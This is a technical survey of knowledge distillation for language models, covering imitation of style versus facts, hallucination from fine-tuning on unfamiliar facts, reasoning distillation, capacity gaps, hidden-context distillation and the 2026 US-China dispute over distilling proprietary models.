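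The datasets have grown too. Lambert puts Alpaca's at roughly 10 million tokens. Tülu 3, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning models, has about 10 billion. The last two each contain around a million examples, so OpenThoughts 3 is larger mainly because its examples are longer. They average around 10,000 tokens, compared with about 200 in Alpaca's dataset. Developers have therefore gone much further in the direction Orca took, replacing bare answers with worked ones.

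But more teacher-written text is not always better. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on all 939,000 examples in Tülu 3. It averaged 51.6 on five benchmarks of reasoning, science and instruction-following. For sequence-level distillation, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher fine-tuned on the same examples. The teacher wrote five responses to every prompt, and the student trained on them averaged 50.5. Although the teacher scored 66.4, training on its responses worked no better than training on the dataset's own.

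Liu and colleagues think this was because the teacher and student had learned from the same data, so the teacher had little to add. To test this, they switched the teacher to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is the same size but had much broader training, and the student's average rose by about four points. The method in this test also used the teacher's probabilities and the student's own text, so sequence-level distillation may not produce a gain of the same size. However, Wang and colleagues' experiment with text-davinci-003 used only the teacher's text, and its results support the same explanation.

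With only 10,000 examples, the same mixed distillation method beat ordinary fine-tuning by up to five points, and the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. The comparison probably understates what teachers contribute. Tülu 3 already contains many model-written responses, so ordinary fine-tuning on it is partly sequence-level distillation from other teachers.

Many developers now add on-policy distillation after the first round of fine-tuning. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that use newer forms of distillation. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have used on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for coding, into a single student. The method suits companies that own their teachers, but *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* describes training on the teacher's text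 alone as the more common and realistic approach.

### Terms of use and the 2026 dispute

A company that sells access to a model also sells text that a competitor could use to train a rival model, and developers have tried to prevent this through their terms of use. When Taori and colleagues released Alpaca, OpenAI's terms already banned using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca partly because of this ban, and also because LLaMA's license was non-commercial and they lacked adequate safety measures.

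AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI still restricts the use of its models' output to develop competitors, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic requires permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, and developers in many countries use it.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Some of the projects closely resemble Alpaca. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original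 research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

The US government objects to the scale of distillation and to how some companies do it. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of model output could be intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments, according to a US official. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

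The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the US view is right, limits on chip exports will do less to hold Chinese developers back, because a team can pay for an answer once and reuse it in training. But student models still need computing power, and AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

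Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies also build on Chinese models. Lambert gives the example of Composer 2.5, a coding model that the American company Cursor made by fine-tuning the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Kimi's developer had released the weights for others to use, whereas the American complaints concern text from closed models whose owners restrict its use in training competitors.

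## What students learn by imitation

A student can write answers that look like its teacher's without being right as often. Alpaca, for example, tied with its teacher in its developers' own evaluation but often made up facts. A student might acquire format and style, facts, methods of reasoning or general ability, and showing that it has acquired each of these requires different evidence.

Style is the easiest thing to measure in what a student learns, because a researcher can compare the length, layout and tone of two models' answers without knowing whether either is correct. To test for facts, the researcher uses closed-book questions, which the student answers without looking anything up. A higher score doesn't prove that the student learned new facts, because training may only have made it better at recalling what it had already learned. The researcher therefore also has to know which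 questions it could answer before training. A student that has learned a method should be able to solve new problems of the same kind, and one that has gained general ability should improve on tasks unlike any in the training data.

### ChatGPT's style without its accuracy

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023). They collected ChatGPT responses that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT. They then trained student models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this text, using GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

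About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall, programming and school mathematics, the students did no better than LLaMA had before the training, and sometimes worse. Training on more conversations did not raise these test scores.

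The factual test was Natural Questions, a set of questions that Wikipedia can answer. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on more conversations mostly made the student's answers resemble ChatGPT's more closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student trained on 20 million tokens also did so 50% of the time, and the one trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agree on this only 83% of the time, so the second student had little room to improve on this measure. A larger base model helped accuracy more. With the same conversations, increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its score on Natural Questions from 10 to 15 and on a news summarization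 test from 28.7 to 30.7. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

One example shows how the raters could have been misled. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the student both wrote an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's list was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout. A rater who does not know the subject can judge layout and tone but not much else. The imitation had some practical value, since the students also learned ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

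The drop from 20 to 15 may overstate how much the 13B student forgot. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it exactly matches the expected one, and a student trained on long conversations is less likely to give a bare name or date. The rise to 27 probably came from learning to answer briefly from what the student had already learned, rather than from new facts, because the targeted dataset had only 6,000 examples and could contain few of the answers in the test.

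### Training on unfamiliar facts

Teaching the student the missing facts can backfire by encouraging it to guess. Suppose the training question is "Where is Benedict located?" and the teacher correctly answers "Hubbard County". If the student has never learned anything about Benedict, fine-tuning raises the probability of that answer even though nothing in the question points to it. The student needs many passes over the data to memorize thousands of such facts, but it can learn their common pattern much more easily. Every answer is specific and sounds certain, and none is "I don't know". The student may then answer other unfamiliar questions the same way, for example by naming a plausible but wrong county.

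Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which is the source of the Benedict question. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size but with different proportions of unknown facts.

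The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, after five to ten passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had memorized them all and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

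Learning to answer an unknown fact in the dataset lowered accuracy about as much as learning to answer a known one raised it. In the most extreme case, after 50 training passes on unknown facts alone, the model answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. The model then answered a little over half of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, however long it trained. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data, which supports the idea of learned guessing.

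Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later researchers have found the same effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at first correctly answered 93% of a separate set of known questions, but its accuracy fell about 15 points as it learned the new facts. It had no such loss when the training data contained only known facts. They also fine-tuned this model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, where facts are mixed with other material, and its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak.

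Kaplan and colleagues conclude instead that new facts overwrite old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. For example, learning that Bergadena, an invented place, is in Greece can shift the model's answer about Milan. They invented up to a million places and trained the model on which country each was in. Some had realistic names, and others had random codes. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With the codes it fell by at most four points, although the model had learned just as many new facts. A general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases.

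This experiment tested only questions that the model used to answer correctly, so it explains forgotten facts better than invented ones. A distilled student could both forget some facts and learn to guess about things it never knew.

If the student doesn't need new facts, a developer can filter out the unfamiliar ones or stop training early. Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and retained nearly all of the old ones. To teach new facts with less forgetting, they added a second loss term that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to two, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Mixing old facts into the new training data is simpler,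 but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that it only partly prevents forgetting.

Filtering is harder when the teacher writes paragraphs rather than one-line answers. A teacher with access to documents also adds more facts that the student has never seen. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on text that a pretrained model had written with or without retrieved documents. Training on the text written with documents made the model less factual.

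### The success of reasoning distillation

A student that has learned a method can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, though it can't work out a fact such as a person's whereabouts by reasoning alone. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, a far larger model that does not reason in this way, solved 9.3%.

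R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes its own solutions and training rewards the correct ones. DeepSeek also trained one of the base models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly with RL for more than 10,000 steps, but the distilled version of that model did better on every test.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
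|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

This comparison depends on how good the RL recipe is. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the distilled model with one that other researchers had trained from the same base using DAPO, a newer RL method. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% and the distilled model 91.4%, although scores this high make it hard to tell two models apart. Distillation also needs a teacher that has already learned to reason. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that further progress may still require larger-scale RL and stronger base models.

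Many teams then copied DeepSeek's recipe, and most tried to improve it by selecting better responses. Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba argue in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) that developers should also consider how well the examples represent the teacher's distribution and what the student can learn from them. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on responses from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

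In one set of experiments, the teacher's responses at a sampling temperature of 0.6 were similar to one another and easy to learn from, while at 1.0 they were more varied and the student's loss stayed higher. After training on 50,000 mathematics responses, the student scored 71.9 on AIME 2025 with the lower temperature and 76.1 with the higher one. Doubling the high-temperature data to 100,000 responses raised the score only to 78.9. Training on 50,000 low-temperature responses and then 50,000 high-temperature ones raised it to 81.3.

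Yan and colleagues also favored responses with many sentences to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student a low one. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a response, even if the student's probability is already too high. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.6, training on a response that contains that token pushes the student further from the teacher. With only a few responses to each prompt, such errors may not average out. With 50,000 high-temperature responses, this selection raised the AIME 2025 score from 76.1 to 79.2. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for its own text, which some closed models no longer provide.

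In a short final stage, the teacher completed solutions that the student had begun, to counter exposure bias, the mismatch between continuing the teacher's text in training and the student's own text in use. This added only 0.3 points on AIME 2025. The full process used 448,000 examples and had the following effect:

| Stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 47.4 | 35.1 | 62.5 |
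| After low-temperature data | 74.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 |
| After high-temperature data | 83.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| After the final stage | 83.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

### Do the new results refute the old ones?

Students can learn more than style by imitation. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's student models solved new competition problems whose answers are easy to check, which they could not have done just by sounding confident. By contrast, training LLaMA on ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 did not improve its mathematics.

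But the training data was very different. Most of the 2023 data was ordinary chat, whereas R1's responses contain the intermediate steps and checks that lead to an answer. There was also much more text. If Yan and colleagues' examples were about as long as those in other recent reasoning datasets, around 10,000 tokens each, their student trained on roughly 4.5 billion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 study. The new datasets also concentrate on a few fields, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that targeted imitation worked far better than broad imitation. They had also written that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a much larger and more varied dataset.

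The base models had changed as well. RL brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0 on AIME 2024 without any text from R1, so the base model must already have had much of what it needed to solve these problems. Larger students also gained more from the same 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's Qwen students scored 28.9 with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 with 7 billion and 72.6 with 32 billion. This agrees with the 2023 finding that a student's base model matters a lot. None of these studies trained the original LLaMA models on R1's reasoning, which would be necessary to find out whether the data or the base model made more difference.

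The evidence on facts has changed less. Yan and colleagues' student gained 36 points on AIME 2025 but only 6 on GPQA Diamond, which they describe as relying heavily on knowledge stored in the weights. The comparison is imperfect because GPQA also requires reasoning. More directly, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that R1's students hallucinated more on three benchmarks than ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. Most of the errors examined in the paper came from faulty reasoning steps, so learning to reason at length does not ensure that a student reasons well about facts.

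There is also little evidence that the students gained general ability. The Alibaba training data covered mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, and the reported tests fall within those fields. These students learned methods that carry over to new problems of the same kinds, which is a substantial gain but narrower than matching the teacher.

### When a stronger teacher is worse

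A student may also be too small to learn from its teacher's best work, a problem that researchers call the capacity gap. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares students of different sizes trained on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used long solutions from a reasoning model and short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. Another used solutions from ordinary Qwen models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

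| Qwen2.5 student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions or the smaller teacher, and the larger students with long solutions or the larger teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow a complicated solution. In support, they found a smaller gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a powerful teacher's text can be harder to predict, which leaves a small student with no clear pattern to learn.

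But the table omits the students' scores before distillation. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) measured these scores in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and found that distillation had made most of the students worse at mathematics. So the experiment in the table had mostly compared how much damage each dataset did. It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removes one of the main advantages of a stronger teacher.

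Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran a new comparison on 15 varied reasoning tasks that the students found difficult, using every correct solution from each teacher. When the teachers differed in size, distillation helped on 11 tasks, and eight of these showed some sign of a capacity gap. When the teachers differed in reasoning length, only two of ten tasks showed such signs. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better. A further test suggested that this was mainly because the more accurate teacher supplied more correct examples, rather than better explanations. Most of these results come from single training runs with small test sets, so the counts are approximate.

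The amount of data probably matters too. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9 on MATH-500 after training on R1's long solutions, but it had 800,000 examples, more than 100 times as many as Li and colleagues' students. A developer should first check that distillation improves the student at all. If it does, there is good reason to prefer a clearly stronger teacher unless the student is very small.

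### Fitting the training to the student

If a small student has trouble, the developer can mix easy and hard examples. Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. Other researchers have blended two teachers. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), students of blended teachers usually do best with an intermediate blend. A developer can also start with a weak teacher and switch to stronger ones as the student improves, much as Yan and colleagues moved from easier samples to more varied ones.

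A developer can also change the teacher instead of the data. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the teacher to write text closer to the student's distribution. They found that doing this with standard distillation destroyed the teacher's own reasoning, so the training also has to preserve the teacher's accuracy.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, did this with RL. They rewarded the new teacher according to:

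reward = task score − β × KL(new teacher‖original teacher) + η × KL(new teacher‖small model)

The task score rewards correct answers, and the β term keeps the teacher close to its original behavior. If η is negative, the teacher also loses reward for differing from the small model, which stands in for the student.

A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters solved 52.6% of a set of fairly hard mathematics problems before training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 46.0%, though it raised the student's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 29.7% to 44.6%. After on-policy distillation, the student solved 50.2% of the mathematics problems with the original teacher and 61.5% with the adapted teacher. Part of the gain may come from the teacher's own improvement, from 62.5% to 66.3%.

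Zhan and colleagues trace such failures to several "traps" in the training signal. In token-level distillation, tiny differences in the probabilities of common words such as "the" can account for much of the loss. The teacher can also be wrong. When the researchers used the teacher's probabilities to compare the student's correct and incorrect solutions, the incorrect solution scored better for 39% of the hardest mathematics prompts and 60% of a set of graduate-level knowledge questions. In on-policy distillation, these scores would steer the student towards the wrong answer.

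With a positive η, the same method makes a teacher that students learn poorly from. The Qwen teacher kept its accuracy, but its student's mathematics score fell to 21.5%. A company might use this method to protect a model from unauthorized distillation.

The damaged students also show that a model can learn the style of reasoning without the method, writing the words that begin a check but not reliably carrying it out. Li and colleagues found that training on long solutions changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" more than those of most other words. In R1's solutions, these words often introduce a useful check. Some of Zhan and colleagues' damaged students reached a correct answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then changed it to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same point, they kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time.

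## When the teacher sees text the student does not

Even a large, well-trained student can fall short of its teacher if the teacher's responses depend on text that the student never sees. How far short it falls depends on whether the student can learn the missing text or infer it from its own input.

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a student model to behave like a teacher whose prompt contains text the student does not see. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes a general method in which the teacher and student start as the same model, so everything the student learns comes from the difference between their prompts.

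The recipe needs a supply of task inputs, such as film reviews to classify, and two templates that turn an input x into a prompt. The teacher's template, T_T, adds detailed instructions, explanations and examples, while the student's template, T_S, adds little or nothing. An answer extractor, f, selects the part of the teacher's response y that the student should learn. For instance, the teacher might add two eight-digit numbers step by step, and the extractor would keep only the sum. Training keeps the teacher's weights fixed and minimizes:

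L = −E[log q(f(y) | T_S(x))], where y is sampled from p(· | T_T(x))

This is the sequence-level loss with separate contexts, where c_T is T_T(x) and c_S is T_S(x).

Snell and colleagues tested this method on ten language tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model. The teacher's prompt described the task and gave two good and two bad examples, while the student received only the raw input. Training raised the student's ROUGE-L score from 9.0 to 34.7, about three quarters of the way to the teacher's 43.4, and the student used 11 times fewer tokens. The student trained on the teacher's token probabilities, which Snell and colleagues estimated from 100 samples at each position. Text alone is a noisier signal, so a developer who has only the teacher's text would probably need more examples.

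### Three kinds of hidden context

| Hidden text | Example | What the student can do |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every example | The refund policy | Learn it |
| Varies, but follows from the student's input | Instructions for the type of product the customer mentions | Learn to infer it |
| Varies, and does not follow from the student's input | The customer's order record | Guess |

A fixed collection of documents works like the refund policy, as long as each question always has the same answer. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) gave a teacher the relevant document and trained a copy of the same model, without the document, to match its probabilities. On questions about roughly 200 documents from each of four sources, including Wikipedia and Reddit, the student could match a model that looked up the text at test time.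 Lookup remained a strong alternative for questions that required combining several facts. Fine-tuning on written answers did worse than matching probabilities, so a student can in principle learn fixed facts, but learning them from text alone is harder.

Snell and colleagues showed how readily a student infers hidden instructions from its input. They trained a student to perform four classification tasks, each identified in the prompt only by a number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each task had its own kind of input, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. It had learned to recognize the task from the input and largely ignored the number. When they mixed the inputs, so that only the number identified the task, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

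Whether a student can infer the hidden text also depends on its ability. The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a strong enough student could work it out. A weaker student cannot infer the solution, just as it cannot infer the contents of an order record it has not seen.

### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" for the difference that remains when a teacher acts on information its student cannot observe. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derived the size of this gap for language models.

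Let z be everything the student sees at some point in a response, r the hidden text, and a the next token. The teacher's distribution is p(a | z, r). The student's is q(a | z), because it has no access to r. Many different hidden texts may be compatible with the same z. Averaged over them, the teacher's distribution is:

p̄(a | z) = E_r[p(a | z, r)]

The average loss is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, averaged over the same hidden texts:

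E_r[KL(p(· | z, r) ‖ q(· | z))] = −E_r[H(p(· | z, r))] − Σₐ p̄(a | z) log q(a | z)

The last term is the cross-entropy between p̄ and q, which equals the entropy of p̄ plus KL(p̄‖q). Substituting this gives:

average loss = H(p̄) − E_r[H(p(· | z, r))] + KL(p̄‖q)

Training the student affects only KL(p̄‖q), which is zero when q equals p̄. The best student therefore reproduces the average of the teacher's distributions. The loss that remains, H(p̄) − E_r[H(p(· | z, r))], is the conditional mutual information I(A; R | Z = z). It measures how much knowing the hidden text would reduce uncertainty about the next token. It is zero if the hidden text is fixed, if it is determined by z, or if the teacher does not use it.

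Weihs and colleagues had already proved that imitation produces the average policy, and Kujanpää and colleagues had already given the same expression for the remaining loss.

The result also holds when the student trains only on sampled text. For a sampled response ŷ, the loss is −log q(ŷ | c_S). Averaged over the hidden texts and the teacher's samples, it becomes:

−Σ_y p̄(y | c_S) log q(y | c_S) = H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

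The best student is again p̄. The lowest possible loss is now H(p̄), which is the mutual information plus the teacher's own average entropy. So a developer cannot tell from the loss alone whether the teacher chose between two answers at random or looked up the right one. If the developer collects only the teacher's most likely response for each context, the student learns the distribution of those responses instead.

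These formulas describe the average over all cases a student might encounter. On a small training file, a student can get below the minimum by memorizing which customer received which reply, but this does not help with new customers.

### A student that guesses the delivery date

In the kettle example, the refund policy (a full refund within 30 days, store credit after that) is the same for everyone, so the student can learn it and it adds nothing to the minimum loss.

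The order record is different. Suppose the record now includes the delivery date, and many customers send the same message about a broken kettle on April 10. Their kettles arrived on March 5, March 15, March 25 or April 5, in equal numbers. The teacher reads the record, states the date and applies the policy.

With the record in its context, the teacher gives the date a probability of 1, so its entropy is zero. Averaging the teacher's predictions over the four records gives each date a probability of 0.25. The remaining loss is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (2 bits), and neither a larger student nor a million more conversations would lower it.

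The trained student gives equal probability to four dates, so the date it writes is right a quarter of the time. The customer sees only that one date, in the teacher's confident wording, in a sentence something like "Your kettle arrived on March 25".

An honest reply, such as "I can't see your order", does not appear in the training data, because the teacher always had the record. Suppose the student gave this reply and each of the four dates a probability of 0.2. Its average loss would rise from ln 4 (1.39 nats) to ln 5 (1.61 nats), so training makes the honest reply less likely.

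The rest of the student's reply follows correctly from the invented date. If it picks March 5, it explains that 36 days have passed and offers store credit. If it picks any of the other dates, it offers a full refund. With random sampling, the offer matches the teacher's 62.5% of the time, so a developer who checked only the offer would overestimate what the student knows.

Leo Gao's 2021 Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes the general argument about behavior cloning, which is supervised training on demonstrations. The student learns the demonstrator's behavior averaged over facts the student cannot see. Sampling from that average is equivalent to guessing the facts and then acting as though one had observed them. Gao was writing about human demonstrators, but the same mathematics applies to a teacher model. A demonstrator who knows more than the student also asks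 fewer questions than the student should, and the student copies that rate. Gao's main concern was that nothing in the student's output indicates that a fact was missing.

### Imitation over several steps

The average policy can be worse than a cautious policy that the teacher never demonstrates. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent faces four doors. The first needs a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes every time. A teacher that knows the good door opens it. A student that imitates this teacher picks one of the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It would do better to learn the code, but the teacher never uses it. For the retailer's student, asking for the order number is the equivalent of opening the first door.

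A student can also treat its own guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so the expert's choice reveals the prize's location. A model trained on these demonstrations picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, an error the paper calls self-delusion. To avoid it, a model has to treat its own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about facts it did not know when it acted. Ordinary next-token prediction does not distinguish the model's own actions from the expert's. Once a student has written "March 25", it continues as if a teacher with the order record had written the date.

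Feedback can correct a wrong guess only if the student uses it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five options, one of them correct. The expert knows which option is correct and usually picks it. The student doesn't know, but after each choice it is told whether it was right, though this feedback is sometimes wrong.

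In some versions of the game, an off-policy student repeated its first choice for 2,000 steps and was right in only one game out of five. It treated its earlier choices as the expert's, and this outweighed the negative feedback. An on-policy student based its choices only on the feedback and matched the expert whenever the feedback was informative. In other versions, the off-policy student also succeeded. Swamy and colleagues calculated both students' behavior from formulas, and found the same advantage for on-policy methods in simulated control tasks.

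On-policy training can therefore help after the conversation reveals the hidden fact, for instance if the customer replies that the kettle came last week, but it cannot help the student state the right date in its first reply.

### Students of a teacher with documents

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which Gekhman and colleagues cite, includes a direct test of sequence-level distillation when the teacher sees text the student does not. Lin and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write biographies of 500 people, with and without retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned the model on one set of biographies or the other and tested it, without documents, on 183 other people. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of a text's claims that are correct.

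| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original model with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Student trained on text written without documents | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Student trained on text written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The student trained on text that the teacher wrote with access to documents made about two more false claims per biography than the other student, and almost no more true ones. The facts about the 500 people could not help it with the 183 others, but it had learned to make that kind of claim and did so for them too.

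A difference of two points from one small model is weak evidence by itself. The effect was much larger when Lin and colleagues then trained the second student to prefer biographies written with documents over those written without them. Its FActScore fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false claims per biography. When they instead trained the first student to prefer the more accurate of the model's own biographies, its score rose to 41.6.

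### Hidden solutions and lost uncertainty

In mathematics, the hidden text is often a worked solution. A teacher that has the solution does not need to explore, so its text contains less exploration. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 problems that it usually failed. They counted occurrences of ten words that tend to express uncertainty, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe".

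Without help, the model solved 30% of the problems and used 182.5 uncertainty words per response. With the full solution in its prompt, including the reasoning, it solved 98% and used 8.8. The responses were also about seven times shorter, but this explains only part of the drop, since the rate of uncertainty words fell from 14 to 5 per thousand tokens. When the prompt contained the solution without the long reasoning behind it, the model still used 159.8 per response.

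Kim and colleagues then used sequence-level distillation to train the same model on 800 of its own correct responses, which it had written either with or without access to the full solution.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

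Every response in both datasets was correct, so filtering for correct answers would have removed none of them. The student trained on the informed teacher's responses learned to write short, confident solutions without having the information that made them possible.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressed uncertainty, because expressing uncertainty gives a model the chance to detect a mistake and try another approach. To test this, they penalized the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no hidden solution. Accuracy fell, though less than under distillation. The penalty also shortened the responses, so the test does not fully separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length.

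Their other experiments used on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with the solution in its prompt. This method can work well on narrow tasks. On a chemistry dataset with six types of problem, it quickly raised scores while shortening responses. Students trained on up to 128 mathematics problems scored high on those problems, with responses up to eight times shorter, but did worse on separate tests than before training. The smallest training sets did the most damage, but even students trained on about 14,000 problems scored below the original model on these tests. Expressing doubt seems to be useful mainly on unfamiliar problems.

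### Where the informed teacher helps most

Hossain and colleagues also studied on-policy self-distillation, measuring how much a hidden solution helps at different points in a student's work. They cut off the student's attempts partway through and had the model continue them, with or without the solution in its prompt. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

| Attempt and model size | With solution | Without solution |
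|---|---|---|
| Originally failed, 1.7B | 77% | 37% |
| Originally failed, 4B | 67% | 50% |
| Originally correct, 1.7B | 99% | 95% |
| Originally correct, 4B | 99% | 97% |

The teacher's advantage is mainly on failed attempts, where it depends most on information the student lacks. About 70% of the attempts used in ordinary on-policy self-distillation did not reach a correct answer, so most of the training was on attempts where the teacher was hardest to imitate. As the averaging result predicts, this left the 1.7-billion-parameter student with more spread-out probabilities than training mainly on correct attempts did. A student's probabilities can therefore become more spread out while its wording becomes more confident, as with the delivery dates.

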